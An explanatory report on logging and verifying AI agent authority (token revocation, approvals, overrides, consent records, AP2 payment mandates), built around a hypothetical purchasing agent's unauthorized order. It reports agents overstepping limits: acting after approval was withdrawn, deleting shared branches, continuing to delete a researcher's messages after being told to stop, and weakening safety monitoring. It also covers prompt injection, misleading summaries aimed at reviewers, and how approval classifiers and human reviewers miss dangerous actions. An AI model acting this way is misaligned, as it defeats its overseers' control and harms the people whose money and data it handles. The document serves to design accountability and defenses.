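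Harbor can ask East's authorization server to cancel the token, using a method that Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu (2013), in *OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation*, defined for OAuth. A successful reply means only that the authorization server processed the request. API Evangelist notes that the standard allows for a delay in which some servers know about the revocation and others don't. What the investigator concludes depends on the length of that delay:

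| When East's ordering service learned | Conclusion about the 10:12 order |
|---|---|
| 10:11 | T had no permission, and East accepted an order it had reason to refuse |
| 10:14 | T had no permission, but East relied on a token that still appeared valid |
| Never | As for 10:14, and East could have accepted more orders until 10:30 |

If the log recorded only Harbor's revocation at 10:10, East would look careless in all three cases. If it recorded only when East learned of the revocation, a 10:12 order would look permitted in the second case. Kühlewind and Birkholz's example record has a single timestamp, so an implementation would need a second one or a matching record from East. East should record the time it learned of the revocation itself, because Harbor knows only when it sent the message.

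The delay matters more for agents because they work faster than people. *The Bureaucracy of Speed* (Parakhin, 2026) compares a token to a cached copy of a past permission. The maximum number of unauthorized calls after a revocation is the agent's call rate multiplied by the token's lifetime. In a sixty-second window, a person making one call per second could make 60, but an agent making 100 per second could make 6,000. T has twenty minutes left at 10:10, enough for 1,200 orders at one per second.

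Parakhin, who works at the identity company Okta, proposes tokens that expire after a fixed number of operations. With a limit of 50, a revoked agent can make at most 50 more calls, however fast it is. A chain of agents could exceed 50 in total if each had its own allowance. The evidence is a simulation whose main results follow directly from the formulas.

Even a prompt revocation doesn't stop work that a service has already accepted. If T's order had entered East's queue at 10:09, East might have processed it at 10:12 without checking the token again. East's log therefore needs the time of acceptance as well as the time of the order. In *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, Zhu and Wang (2026) also propose that each service install a "fence", a point after which it refuses anything that depends on the withdrawn authority. Work it accepted before the fence has to be accounted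 for. In their small test suite, one run recorded the revocation but had no fence, and a scheduled action still went through. Both runs with a revocation and a fence blocked it. When a service can't report its state, their protocol returns "indeterminate" rather than assuming the agent has stopped.

T may not have known about the revocation either. Santos-Grueiro tested five models on eighteen tasks with a prompt that allowed a change only while the approval and its conditions still held. Partway through, the owner withdrew the approval or changed one of the conditions. The table gives the number of runs in which the agent completed the task without authorization:

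| Model | No notice | Notice sent | Status tool available |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |

(Fable's totals are lower because its provider refused some of the runs.) The first column is poor evidence of disobedience, since the agents' tools could not reveal some of the changes. The notice column can also mislead. In twelve of Qwen's fifteen cases, the model sent the change together with its preparation, before a notice could arrive. A reviewer who didn't know the time of the notice would think Qwen had ignored it. Harbor should therefore log when it told T, as well as when the revocation happened and when East learned of it.

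Deployed products have had related failures. Santos-Grueiro found seventeen security advorisories for since-fixed flaws in Cursor, OpenClaw and Claude Code in which an approval did not cover what the agent did. In five of them, something changed after the approval. One OpenClaw action was waiting in a queue when the policy became stricter, and it ran anyway.

### Spending limits and unknown outcomes

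"Orders up to €2,000" could limit each order or the total. If it limits the total, T has only €70 left after 10:12, but its token is unchanged. Zhou and Zhang give a similar example in which a user wants one item and two purchasing agents each have permission to buy one. Together the agents buy two, though neither exceeds its limit. The log therefore has to include what the agents have already spent.

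*Provable Authority* addresses this problem by reserving part of the limit before a payment. In its example, an agent has $5,000 left for the month when two $4,000 payments arrive at once. The software checks the balance and sets the money aside in one indivisible step, so it reserves $4,000 for the first payment and the second fails.

The design also separates the history of a grant from its current validity. A versioned company record states who may act, for what purpose and within what limits. Each grant to an agent refers to a version of that record, and an amendment or revocation adds a linked entry without changing the old one. At payment, the software checks the current status or relies on a recent signed snapshot. It logs the snapshot, the time of the check and the maximum age allowed. If East worked this way, its entry would record the revocation lag directly. For example, it might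 show that at 10:12 East relied on a status from 10:08 and accepted anything less than five minutes old.

Blackburn and colleagues describe their own company's architecture and illustrate it with a scenario, but they report no evaluation. Santos-Grueiro built and tested a related mechanism, in which an approval service issues a single-use reservation for one exact change. The accompanying check added less than a millisecond on average to operations that took about 50 milliseconds. However, a reservation can remain valid until it expires even if the approval behind it is revoked, so this mechanism also has a lag.

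Reservations also leave a problem that Zhou and Zhang consider unsolved. Suppose T's request to East times out at 10:12, and T can't tell whether East took the order. If Harbor releases the reserved €1,930, T might buy the seals twice. If Harbor holds the money indefinitely, it could block a legitimate purchase. Ordinary software retries with the same reference number so that the service can recognize a duplicate. But an agent may replan after a timeout and split the order or switch tools, so the reference number no longer matches. Revoking T's permission would block a retry but wouldn't settle whether the first order went through. Until East confirms the outcome, the record should list it as "unknown" and keep the authorization under which T sent the request.

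Some services can cancel a request, some can detect duplicates and some can report what happened. Zhou and Zhang leave open what a company can guarantee when it combines services with different abilities. They also say it is hard to preserve the limits of an approval when agents summarize it for one another, and to detect effects that a tool's interface doesn't reveal. For example, a tool could start forwarding data to another company while its name and inputs stayed the same.

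Tests can also miss that an agent has far more permission than it needs, because the agent can still complete its task properly. Zhou and Zhang want benchmarks to measure the unauthorized actions an agent could have taken as well as those it took. A record of T's orders alone would not show that its token allowed orders of any size.

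## Human approvals and overrides

T had permission to place its €1,930 order with East, but the order Omar had approved was for €1,850 from North. An approval is a human's decision to let a particular proposed action, or a defined class of actions, go ahead. Several other events can look like approvals in a log:

| Event before the order | What it establishes |
|---|---|
| Permission: Harbor lets T place orders up to €2,000 | An order of this size was within T's limits |
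| Instruction: Dana asks for pump seals | Dana wanted seals |
| No objection: the software tells Omar that an order will go out in sixty seconds, and he does nothing | Omar could have stopped the order, if he saw the notice |
| Automatic decision: a rule or an AI model passes the order | The order met the rule, or the model found no fault with it |
| Approval: Omar sees the proposed order and accepts it | A human agreed to this order |

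Instructions are probably the easiest to mistake for approvals. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a mode of the company's coding agent, Claude Code, in which a classifier (an AI model that allows or blocks each proposed action) replaces the human approver. It also gives several examples of this mistake. In one, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", meaning old lines of work on the code. The agent picked out branches on the shared server and tried to delete them, although the user may have meant only the local copies. Under Anthropic's rule, a request authorizes what it specifies, and anything the agent chooses for itself is unauthorized until the user agrees.

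The rule is hard to apply. Anthropic tested the classifier on 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped, and the classifier let 17% of them through. In most of the misses it examined, Anthropic found that the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated something in the session as consent, such as a vague request or the user's earlier approval of a similar action. A person reading the log afterward could make the same mistake. OpenAI reported in October 2026 that agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring.

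Subagents make it harder to tell who authorized an action. In Claude Code, a subagent's instructions come from the agent above it but appear where a user's message would, so every task looks fully authorized in the subagent's context. Anthropic therefore checks the task when it is handed over, while it is still possible to see that an agent chose it. Harbor's log should likewise record who wrote each instruction. If the purchasing agent had told T to use East, T's log might contain a clear order to do so, even though no human had given one.

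A failure to object needs its own label too. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, suggests a short countdown for reversible actions, which then go ahead unless the user cancels them. That may be a sensible design, but if the software logged such an action as "approved by Omar", nobody could tell whether Omar had agreed to it or simply not responded. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes a related feature of OpenAI's Operator agent, a "watch mode" that requires the user's active supervision on sensitive sites such as email. A log of such a session could show that the user was present, but not that they agreed to each step.

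Automatic decisions come from several sources. Claude Code's auto mode allows an action if it uses a tool on a built-in safe list, if the user has written a rule allowing it, if it edits a file inside the project, or if a classifier approves it. The log should name the source, because a reader who sees only "approved" might assume that someone checked the action. If the source is a model, the log should also record its version and the information it received. Anthropic's classifier, for example, doesn't see the results of the agent's earlier steps, so it can't tell whether the agent looked up a job number or invented it.

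### The fields of an approval record

A useful record of Omar's decision might look like this:

```
{
  "approval_id": "ap-3107",
  "approver": "omar",
  "authority": "spending limit EUR 5000, set 2026-03-01",
  "shown": "Order 40 pump seals from North, EUR 1850.00",
  "alternatives": ["East, EUR 1930.00", "edit", "reject"],
  "decision": "approve",
  "displayed_at": "2026-11-02T10:06:41Z",
  "decided_at": "2026-11-02T10:07:02Z",
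  "expires_at": "2026-11-02T10:30:00Z",
  "use": "single"
}
```

Leaving out any of these makes a different question unanswerable:

| Missing field | Question that fails |
|---|---|
| Approver | Which human approved the order? |
| Approver's authority | Could Omar approve an order of this size? |
| Exact action shown | Did he approve this order or a different one? |
| Alternatives offered | Did he choose North over East, or see only North? |
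| Decision | Did he approve the order, edit it or reject it? |
| Times | Did he decide before the order went out, and how long did he take? |
| Expiry | Was the approval still valid at 10:12? |
| Single or standing use | Could T rely on it for another order? |

The record shows that Omar saw East's offer and passed it over, so T's order went against his choice. If the prompt had listed only North, we could not tell from the record what he thought of East.

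The authority field should contain Omar's spending limit as of 10:07, because Harbor may change it later. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) adds that reviewers need the expertise to judge what they approve and should not benefit from approving it. A log can't establish that a reviewer has this expertise, but if it names both the requester and the approver, an auditor can at least find purchases that Dana approved for herself.

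An approval prompt may show only a small part of what an action does. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 incident reports, and 31 of them involved prompts that displayed a command but not its effect on the user's files. Someone who approves "python3 setup.py" allows whatever code is in that script. Harbor therefore needs to store the text of the prompt, to show what the approver could have known, and the full details of the action, to show what the command did.

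### Binding the approval to the order

Omar's approval would have stopped the order from East only if some piece of software had compared the two. A hash makes this comparison simple. Suppose all of T's orders pass through a gateway that Harbor controls:

1. T proposes an order. The gateway writes the item, quantity, supplier and total in a fixed format and computes their hash.
2. The gateway builds Omar's prompt from the same values, so that he sees what it hashed.
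3. Omar approves, and the gateway stores the hash in the approval record.
4. T sends the order. The gateway writes the actual values in the same format and computes their hash.
5. If the hashes match and the approval is unexpired and unused, the gateway marks it as used and passes the order on. Otherwise it refuses.

For the order at 10:12, the comparison would look like this, with made-up hashes:

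```
approved  pump-seals|40|North|EUR|1850.00  ->  5d20c8...
sent      pump-seals|40|East|EUR|1930.00   ->  a97c14...
```

The hashes differ, so the gateway refuses the order. The fixed format is necessary because "1850" and "1850.00" have different hashes. The record should keep the values as well as the hashes.

The gateway has to make the comparison itself, and T must have no other route to East. If T reported the hash of its own order, it could copy the approved hash. Omar could also sign the record with a key that only he holds, which would prevent Harbor from replacing the hash later without detection.

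A hash can still match after the action has changed if the approved values refer to something editable, such as a script. If Omar approved "python3 setup.py" and someone then edited the script, the hash of the command would stay the same, so the gateway would have to hash the script as well. Without the single-use mark, T could also place the approved order with North twice, because the hashes would match both times.

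Exact matching can also be too strict. If North added €12 for delivery, the order would fail and Omar would have to approve it again. Harbor could let him approve a limit instead, such as seals from North for at most €1,900. The hash would then prove only that nobody had altered the limit, so the gateway would also have to check each order against it. A looser limit covers more orders that Omar hasn't seen. If he had approved seals from any supplier for at most €2,000, T's order would have been proper.

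### Dynamic linking in payment law

EU payment law has required this kind of binding for years. Banks must often verify a payer with two independent factors, such as a phone and a fingerprint, which the law calls strong customer authentication. For remote electronic payments, Article 5 of Delegated Regulation 2018/389 also requires dynamic linking. The bank must tell the payer the amount and the payee, and the authentication code must be specific to both. Any change to either invalidates the code. If Omar had authorized a bank payment of €1,850 to North under this rule, T could not have used his code to pay East €1,930.

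The article also requires banks to protect the integrity of the information the payer sees. This is useful for agents, because an agent may write the summary its approver reads. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus* mentions work by Google DeepMind on attacks that present reviewers with harmless-looking summaries. Anthropic hides the agent's explanations from its classifier so that they can't lead it to a bad decision, but a human approver may have little else to base a decision on.

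Dynamic linking has gaps that Harbor shouldn't copy. For a batch of payments, the code must be specific to the total and the payees, but the article doesn't mention each payee's share. On that wording alone, an agent could move money between two approved payees without invalidating the code. The rule also doesn't cover what the money buys, so a code for €1,850 to North would be valid whether the payment was for seals or hoses.

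The rule is still in force, although the EU is replacing the law behind it. *Two EU sites, two clocks* (Berryman, 2026) reports that the Council of the EU adopted its position on the new legislation on 29 October 2026 by 27 votes to 0, and that the European Parliament still has to vote. Finologee, a vendor of software for banks, expects the new regulation to apply generally 21 months after it enters into force. On that timetable, the current rules would last until at least late 2028. The UK has the same rule in the FCA's *Strong Customer Authentication and Common and Secure Methods of Communication*.

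### Overrides

An override is a human's decision that changes what would otherwise have happened. There are four common kinds:

| Override | Example at Harbor | What the record must keep |
|---|---|---|
| Reject | Omar refuses the order from North | The proposed order, his reason, and whether he ruled out more than this order |
| Edit | Omar cuts the quantity from 40 to 30 | Both versions, and who chose each value |
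| Stop | Dana halts T partway through a set of orders | When she gave the command, when T halted, and what it had already done |
| Force through | Omar overrules a block on a new supplier | The blocked order, the rule or model that blocked it, his reason, and his authority to overrule it |

All four records need to include the step the agent proposed. Without it, an order that a person edited looks like the agent's original proposal, and a rejected order may not be recorded at all. If Harbor logged only the orders that went ahead, its approval rate would always appear to be 100%.

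A rejection can leave it unclear whether the person objects to one action or to the whole approach. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), which draws on interviews with 18 software practitioners and a survey of 115, recommends that permission systems distinguish between the two. Agents often try another route after a refusal. When the automatic reviewer in Cursor, a coding tool, blocks an action, it sends the agent an explanation, and the agent can narrow the action or choose a different tool. If Omar rejected North's seals because they were the wrong size, T shouldn't buy the same seals from East. The rejection record should therefore include his reason and a link to whatever T proposed next.

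Some systems treat editing and confirmation as separate steps. Amazon's Bedrock Agents can ask a user for confirmation, or hand control back so the user can change the details or add context. After an edit, the gateway has to compute a new hash, because Omar approved 30 seals instead of the 40 that T proposed.

An agent may keep acting after a user tells it to stop. Yan cites a case in which a safety researcher told an agent to confirm before acting, but it began deleting messages from the researcher's inbox and did not stop when told to. If the log recorded the episode only as "stopped by user", nobody could tell which deletions came after the command to stop.

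When a user overrides a block, the record of the override can be lost. Claude Code's auto mode has a class of actions that the classifier is never supposed to approve, such as sending a company's secrets to an outside service. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) explains that a user who wants such an action has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. If the user runs it, an ordinary command log would not show that an agent had proposed the command and a classifier had blocked it. A shared identifier for the blocked proposal and the later command would link them, but the user's own tools would have to record it.

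### "Always allow"

Many permission prompts include an option to stop asking, so one click can also approve later actions that nobody has seen. Anthropic reports that by June 2026 almost half of Claude Code's active command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules allowed any Python or Node program, which Anthropic considers practically the same as allowing every command. A quarter of interactive sessions began in a mode that skips permission prompts.

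Suppose that on 9 March, while reviewing an order, Omar clicked "always allow orders up to €2,000". That approval would cover T's order in November, but Omar had never seen that order, its price or the supplier's name. It would therefore be misleading to log the order as "approved by Omar" rather than "covered by Omar's standing approval of 9 March". The standing approval would not satisfy Harbor's policy, which requires an approval that names the supplier and the total.

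A standing approval as broad as this is practically a permission, and Harbor should record it like one, with its exact wording, its expiry and any later changes. Each order that relies on it should refer to the version in force. No human reviews the order itself. Businesses may soon make many payments this way. The law firm Ashfords, in *When an AI agent makes the wrong payment, who carries the loss?* (2026), gives the example of an agent that pays every invoice matching an approved purchase order. A signed mandate is a more formal kind of standing approval.

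It can be hard to tell which standing approvals applied at a given moment. Auto mode ignores rules broad enough to let the agent run arbitrary code, but it leaves them in the user's settings, and they apply again when the user switches to another mode. An investigator with a copy of the settings file would also need to know which mode the session was in.

Software could also infer standing approvals from past behavior, for instance by concluding from ten approved orders that Omar trusts North. Salerno and colleagues advise against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference, since the approvals may reflect fatigue. Approvals can also conflict with a user's earlier judgments. Before a simulated day with an AI assistant, participants in Yan's study judged examples of what it might do. During the day they faced prompts for 56 unrequested actions that they had earlier said the assistant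 should never take, and they approved 24 of them. Yan suggests that software could propose a narrow rule, such as one for a single recipient, and let the user confirm it. Harbor could then record Omar's own decision instead of an inference from his past approvals.

### How closely people look

In March 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts, and by August the figure was 97%. Most prompts are probably for harmless commands, so these rates don't prove that users are careless. Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented for approval, though they may often just have wanted a different one.

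Anthropic published a more informative controlled study in August. A research vendor had 1,053 paid professional testers work with the coding agent, and in each session replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Of these testers, 143 (13.6%) refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's classifier blocked 89% of the same commands, but 110 got past both the tester and the classifier.

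The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users, although they knew they were being evaluated. Anthropic was also arguing for auto mode, which became the default for many customers that month. The article doesn't explain how the vendor decided when the dangerous prompt would appear, so the testers who saw it late may have differed from the others in ways besides fatigue.

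The figures allow a rough estimate of how much an approval tells an investigator. Suppose that one prompt in 1,000 is dangerous, and that people approve 97% of harmless prompts and 86.4% of dangerous ones. The dangerous share of approved prompts is then:

(0.001 × 0.864) / (0.001 × 0.864 + 0.999 × 0.97) ≈ 0.00089

About one approved prompt in 1,120 would be dangerous, only slightly fewer than before review. A refusal is more informative, since about one refused prompt in 220 would be dangerous. The two approval rates come from different groups of people, so these figures are imprecise, but an approval would be weak evidence of safety even if the rates were somewhat off.

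Yan tested people outside the software industry. In the simulated day, 113 participants supervised an assistant that took 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the task. One group decided on every action. For a second group, a model screened the actions and passed ten of them on, including all seven unrequested ones. The third group wrote standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for four categories of action, and chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules. The table gives the share of prompts that participants approved for some of the unrequested actions:

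| Unrequested action | Decided on everything | Model screened first | Own standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm a flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |
| Buy a $25 lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |
| All seven | 40% | 46% | 67% |

The model had singled out every unrequested action, and people still approved almost half of them. Some of these approvals may have been sincere, since a traveler might welcome a call to the airport. An approval can extend a task as well as confirm it, so Harbor should keep Dana's original request next to whatever Omar approves. The last column is harder to interpret, because participants in that group saw a prompt only if their own rule was "ask". The assistant was simulated, and nobody's money or messages were at risk. Participants in all three groups reported a strong sense of control.

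People describe their own attention more favorably. Of the 107 practitioners who answered Salerno and colleagues' questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully and 20.6% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, and the researchers suspect the real share is higher.

Many users stop approving individual actions as they gain experience. In an Anthropic study covered by The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users let Claude Code run without manual approval in about 20% of sessions. The share exceeded 40% among users with at least 750 sessions, while the rate of interruptions rose from 5% to about 9%, according to the notes on jc-aiwiki. Part of the shift may come from users changing a default setting that requires approval for every action, according to the study's text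 in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). An experienced user's log could therefore contain few approvals and more overrides, so a lack of approvals isn't enough to conclude that the agent ran unsupervised.

### What a careless approval still proves

If people approve most dangerous commands, a bare line such as "approved, Omar, 10:07" is largely worthless as evidence that Omar exercised any judgment. A full record also shows what he approved, even if he clicked without reading. He approved €1,850 to North, and nobody can use that click to show that he agreed to an order from East.

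The displayed content also helps explain a mistake, though how much blame the approver deserves is a separate question. Suppose T had sent Omar the order from East and he had approved it. If the prompt left out the supplier's name, he couldn't have noticed the change, and Harbor would need a better prompt. If the name was there and he missed it, Harbor would need a better way of reviewing orders.

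Decision time is more useful for ruling out careful review than for proving it. If Omar approved a two-page order half a second after it appeared, he hadn't read it, but if he took four minutes, he may have read every line or been away from his desk. In Yan's study, participants who decided on every action spent about eight seconds on each prompt. Those whose actions a model had screened spent about twelve, but still approved slightly more of the unrequested actions. The number of prompts Omar had already answered that day would also be worth logging, given how far the testers' refusal rate fell.

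*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* recommends a more direct test: planting known errors to see whether the reviewer catches them. Harbor could occasionally show Omar a fake order for seals at ten times the usual price. The gateway must not place the order if he approves it, and the log has to mark it as a test so that no auditor later counts it as a real decision. Omar's approval of the order from North would be decent evidence that he had checked it if he had refused 19 of the last 20 fake orders, but it would show little more than that he had clicked a button if he had refused only two.

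## Consent records and signed mandates

Omar approved one order and could see its price and supplier. People also agree in advance to actions whose details nobody knows yet, usually by accepting some terms once. Software often records this as "consent", a word that covers both permission for an agent to act and the quite different permission for a company to process personal data.

A person can give either one without the other. Take the hiking boots that Dana wants to buy for herself with her own card:

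| What Dana does | Consent to data processing | Authorization to buy |
|---|---|---|
| Ticks a box letting the agent's vendor analyze her past orders to suggest boots | Yes | No |
| Tells the agent to buy one particular pair, but refuses the analysis | No | Yes |

In the second case, East still has to process her address to deliver the boots. Consent is only one of several legal grounds for doing so under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. A log entry that reads "consent: yes" could describe either case, and it would be no defense for a vendor whose agent bought boots in the first case.

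### What a consent record holds

Records of data consent are much older than records of agents' authority. GDPR Article 7(1) requires an organization that relies on consent to be able to demonstrate that the person consented. *Implementing ISO/IEC TS 27560:2023 Consent Records and Receipts for GDPR and DGA* (Pandit, Lindquist and Krog, 2024) points out that the article doesn't specify what form the evidence should take. Under Recital 42, the person should at least know who controls the data and for what purposes.

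ISO/IEC's *Privacy technologies — Consent record information structure* (2023) specifies how to record a person's consent, which it defines as "freely given, specific, and informed agreement" to the processing of their data. It therefore doesn't cover agreement to a purchase. The organization must keep the version of the notice that the person saw, and the time and manner of their consent. It can also give the person a consent receipt, which refers to the record or copies parts of it. Consent receipts come from an earlier specification by the Kantara Initiative, an identity-standards group. A receipt is useful in a dispute because the organization no longer has the only copy. But the ISO version requires only two fields, an identifier and a schema version, so a valid receipt may contain little else.

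The record itself has four sections, and much of it would suit agents:

| Section | Contents | Use for an agent's authority |
|---|---|---|
| Header | Identifier, creation time, schema | Carries over unchanged |
| Processing | Purposes, types of data, storage period, notice, way to withdraw | The notice and the way to withdraw carry over, and the purpose becomes the task |
| Parties | The organization in control, third parties, authorities | The companies carry over |
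| Events | Consent given or withdrawn, when, how and for how long | Becomes a history of grants and revocations |

Three things are missing: the agent's identity, a spending limit, and whether the agent may delegate to another agent. The list of third parties covers who may receive Dana's data, not who may spend her money, so it doesn't give the agent a right to delegate. ISO/IEC lets organizations add fields, so Harbor could define fields for all three. Other companies would need to adopt the same definitions before their software could act on them.

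Pandit and colleagues also warn that a record alone does not show that consent was valid. The record contains or links to the facts, but somebody still has to judge whether the notice was clear and the choice was free. The document is a technical specification, a step short of a full international standard. StandICT.eu's *Privacy technologies* listed it as under revision in July 2026.

### The Agent Payments Protocol

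A mandate is a user's signed statement of what an agent may buy or do, in a form that a third party can check. The most detailed design is the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google announced in September 2025. At launch it had intent, cart and payment mandates, according to PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce*, and older descriptions still use those names. The current specification, AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, has two kinds. The checkout mandate covers what the agent may buy and goes to the merchant. The payment mandate covers the payment and goes to the companies that handle it. Each can be closed, authorizing one final purchase, or open, setting limits on a purchase the agent has yet to find.

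Suppose Dana is holding her phone while the agent shops. The purchase then goes roughly like this:

1. The agent fills a cart at East, and East signs the final checkout, with the items and the total.
2. The agent drafts the two closed mandates and passes them to a "trusted surface", a screen that must run on ordinary code with no AI model involved.
3. The trusted surface shows Dana the contents, authenticates her, for example by fingerprint, and signs both mandates with her key.
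4. The agent sends the payment mandate to the credential provider, such as her digital wallet, which checks it and returns a payment token.
5. The agent gives East the token and the checkout mandate. East checks that the mandate matches the current cart and starts the payment.
6. The payment processor checks the payment mandate and signs a payment receipt. East signs a checkout receipt.

If Dana wants the agent to buy the boots later, without her, she signs open mandates before any cart exists. According to AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, the agent must first state its interpretation of her request, and she must confirm it. The open mandates contain the agent's public key, so a thief without the matching private key can't use them. When the agent finds suitable boots, it signs the closed mandates itself and presents them with Dana's open ones. East and the wallet must then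 check the purchase against her limits and refuse it if there is a limit they don't recognize. East can also ask Dana to come back and approve the final cart.

| Mandate | Contents | Signer if Dana is present | Signer if Dana is absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open checkout | Acceptable items and merchants | Not used | Dana |
| Open payment | Limits on amount, payee and card | Not used | Dana |
| Closed checkout | The checkout that East signed | Dana | The agent |
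| Closed payment | Final amount, payee and card | Dana | The agent |

Where this table says "Dana", the signing key may not be hers, because AP2 allows two arrangements. In one, the trusted surface signs with a credential that an outside issuer, such as her bank, gave her. In the other, the company that provides the agent asks her and then signs with its own key. The documentation's worked examples of open mandates carry the label "agent-provider-key-1", so the user's signature in those examples is really the provider's.

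Hashes tie the documents together, much as a hash tied Omar's approval to one order:

| Document | Contains the hash of |
|---|---|
| Open payment mandate | The open checkout mandate |
| Closed checkout mandate | East's signed checkout and, if Dana is absent, the open checkout mandate |
| Closed payment mandate | The same signed checkout and, if Dana is absent, the open payment mandate |
| Each receipt | The closed mandate it answers |

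If East raised the price after signing the checkout, the hash in both closed mandates would no longer match. If East uses AP2 with the Universal Commerce Protocol, the checkout mandate must also contain East's signature, so the later signature on the mandate covers East's earlier one.

### A disputed pair of boots

Suppose Dana signs open mandates on 20 November with these limits:

```
item        Ridgeline boots, women's 39, quantity 1
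merchants   East or North
amount      at most EUR 180.00
expires     27 November 2026
```

On 23 November the agent buys a pair from East for €165. In December Dana sees the charge and tells her bank that she never ordered anything from East.

The card network can produce the payment mandates and the payment receipt. These show a payment of €165 to East, within a limit of €180, and list East as an allowed payee. They don't show what Dana bought, because the network has only the hash of the checkout. An investigator has to get the checkout mandate from East or the agent. AP2 has no automated way to request it yet, but suggests using the hash as the reference number. After obtaining the mandate, the investigator recomputes the hash, confirms that it matches the one in the payment mandate, checks the signatures and receipts, and compares the items with Dana's limits.

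| What the investigator finds | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| The checkout lists Ridgeline boots, size 39 | The purchase was within the limits Dana signed |
| The checkout lists size 41 | The purchase was outside the limits, and East should have refused it |
| The checkout lists size 39, but Dana received size 41 | The mandates are in order, and the dispute is about delivery, on which they have no evidence |

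AP2 leaves others to decide how long records are kept. If East and the agent had both deleted the checkout mandate, the network could prove that someone signed for a payment of up to €180 to East, but not what the payment was for. East's copy of the open mandate may also be incomplete, because the agent must protect Dana's privacy by revealing only the parts East needs. East might therefore never learn that North was also acceptable.

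The limits can also be unclear. AP2 defines the maximum amount of a purchase as a whole number of cents, but the example beside the definition is 100.50. The example of an overall budget is "1000.00" with a currency but no stated unit, so a reader could take it for $1,000 or $10. An error like this is easy to fix in a draft but would be awkward to find in a signed mandate during a dispute.

AP2 is still a draft in other respects. Google has donated it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry group for authentication standards, whose working groups will continue developing it. The alliance's head, Andrew Shikiar, wrote in the World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (2026) that the industry still had to establish open standards for verifiable human authorization. EMVCo, which sets the technical standards for chip cards, has asked for comments on its own draft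 framework for agents that pay by card. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026) notes that merchants, card issuers and networks don't routinely exchange information about what a consumer authorized. So for most card purchases today, Dana's bank would have no mandate to examine.

AP2 also doesn't cover one agent passing a mandate to another. If Dana's agent handed the purchase to a subagent, the specification would not define how to record the handoff.

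### Using a mandate twice

Suppose Dana's agent buys the boots, gets no reply because of a network fault, and tries again. The mandates are still valid and the second purchase is within every limit. AP2 forbids the agent to reuse an open mandate until it has a signed rejection of the first attempt. But AP2 also assumes that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, in which planted text takes control of an agent, and it treats every agent as a potential attacker. A rule that only the agent enforces is therefore weak protection. AP2 asks developers to put the check in ordinary code that the model can't influence, but the wallet, network and processor don't have to reject a second use.

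In *Zero-Trust Runtime Verification for Agentic Payment Protocols* (2026), Lan, Kaul and colleagues at eBay propose a gateway in front of the merchant that adds two checks. First, the gateway computes a hash of the task, agent, merchant and scope and compares it with a hash in the signed mandate, so nobody can use a mandate for one merchant at another. Second, each mandate includes a nonce, a number meant to be used once, and the gateway refuses any nonce it has already seen. It looks up and records the nonce in one indivisible step, so two simultaneous requests with the same nonce can't both pass.

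The researchers built the gateway in Python and sent it simulated purchases for a mock merchant. For comparison they wrote a baseline that checked only signatures and expiry times. They also tried each new check alone:

| Checks | Same purchase repeated | Mandate redirected elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Signature and expiry only | Accepted | Accepted |
| With the context hash | Accepted | Blocked |
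| With the nonce | Blocked | Accepted |
| With both | Blocked | Blocked |

The full gateway stopped all the attacks, and the baseline stopped none. Verification took about 3.8 milliseconds on average at 10,000 transactions per second, mostly for the ordinary signature check.

The 100% and 0% follow from the design. The baseline had no check that could have caught these attacks, and a gateway that refuses every known nonce will refuse a repeated one. The separate results are more useful because they show that neither check can replace the other. The baseline is also weaker than the current specification, because the paper dates from February, before version 0.2 required the merchant to match each mandate to its latest checkout.

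The nonce check would also need to change for version 0.2. When Dana is absent, the agent signs the closed mandates and can put a new nonce in each. Two purchases under one open mandate would then have different nonces, and the gateway would accept both. To catch the second pair of boots, somebody has to count how often the agent has used Dana's open mandate.

Lan and colleagues also consider an attacker who finds valid mandates in debugging logs and resubmits them. A company that keeps mandates as evidence therefore has to protect them as it would live tokens, at least until they expire.

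The researchers acknowledge that the gateway can't detect an agent that obtains a proper mandate for the wrong purpose, for example after a prompt injection. Blackburn and colleagues list a similar remaining risk for their own design, that someone could deceive a properly authorized person.

### Consent evidence inside a token

AP2's mandates are separate documents. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Authorization Integration Framework*, would instead put evidence of consent in the OAuth access token, so that any service could receive it, not only a shop. The agent sends the authorization server a proposed policy, such as permission to add items to a cart up to an amount of 50. The server shows the user what the draft calls the "interpreted operation", and the user confirms it. The server then issues a token that includes these claims:

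```
"evidence": {
  "id": "evidence-xyz",
  "user_confirmation": { ... },
  "as_signature": "..."
},
"audit_trail": {
  "evidence_ref": "evidence-xyz",
  "semantic_expansion_level": "medium"
}
```

The authorization server creates the "as_signature", which proves that the server recorded a confirmation. This is weaker evidence than a signature made with the user's own key. But the server's owner is neither the user nor the agent's vendor, so it has less reason to invent a confirmation than a vendor signing for its own customers.

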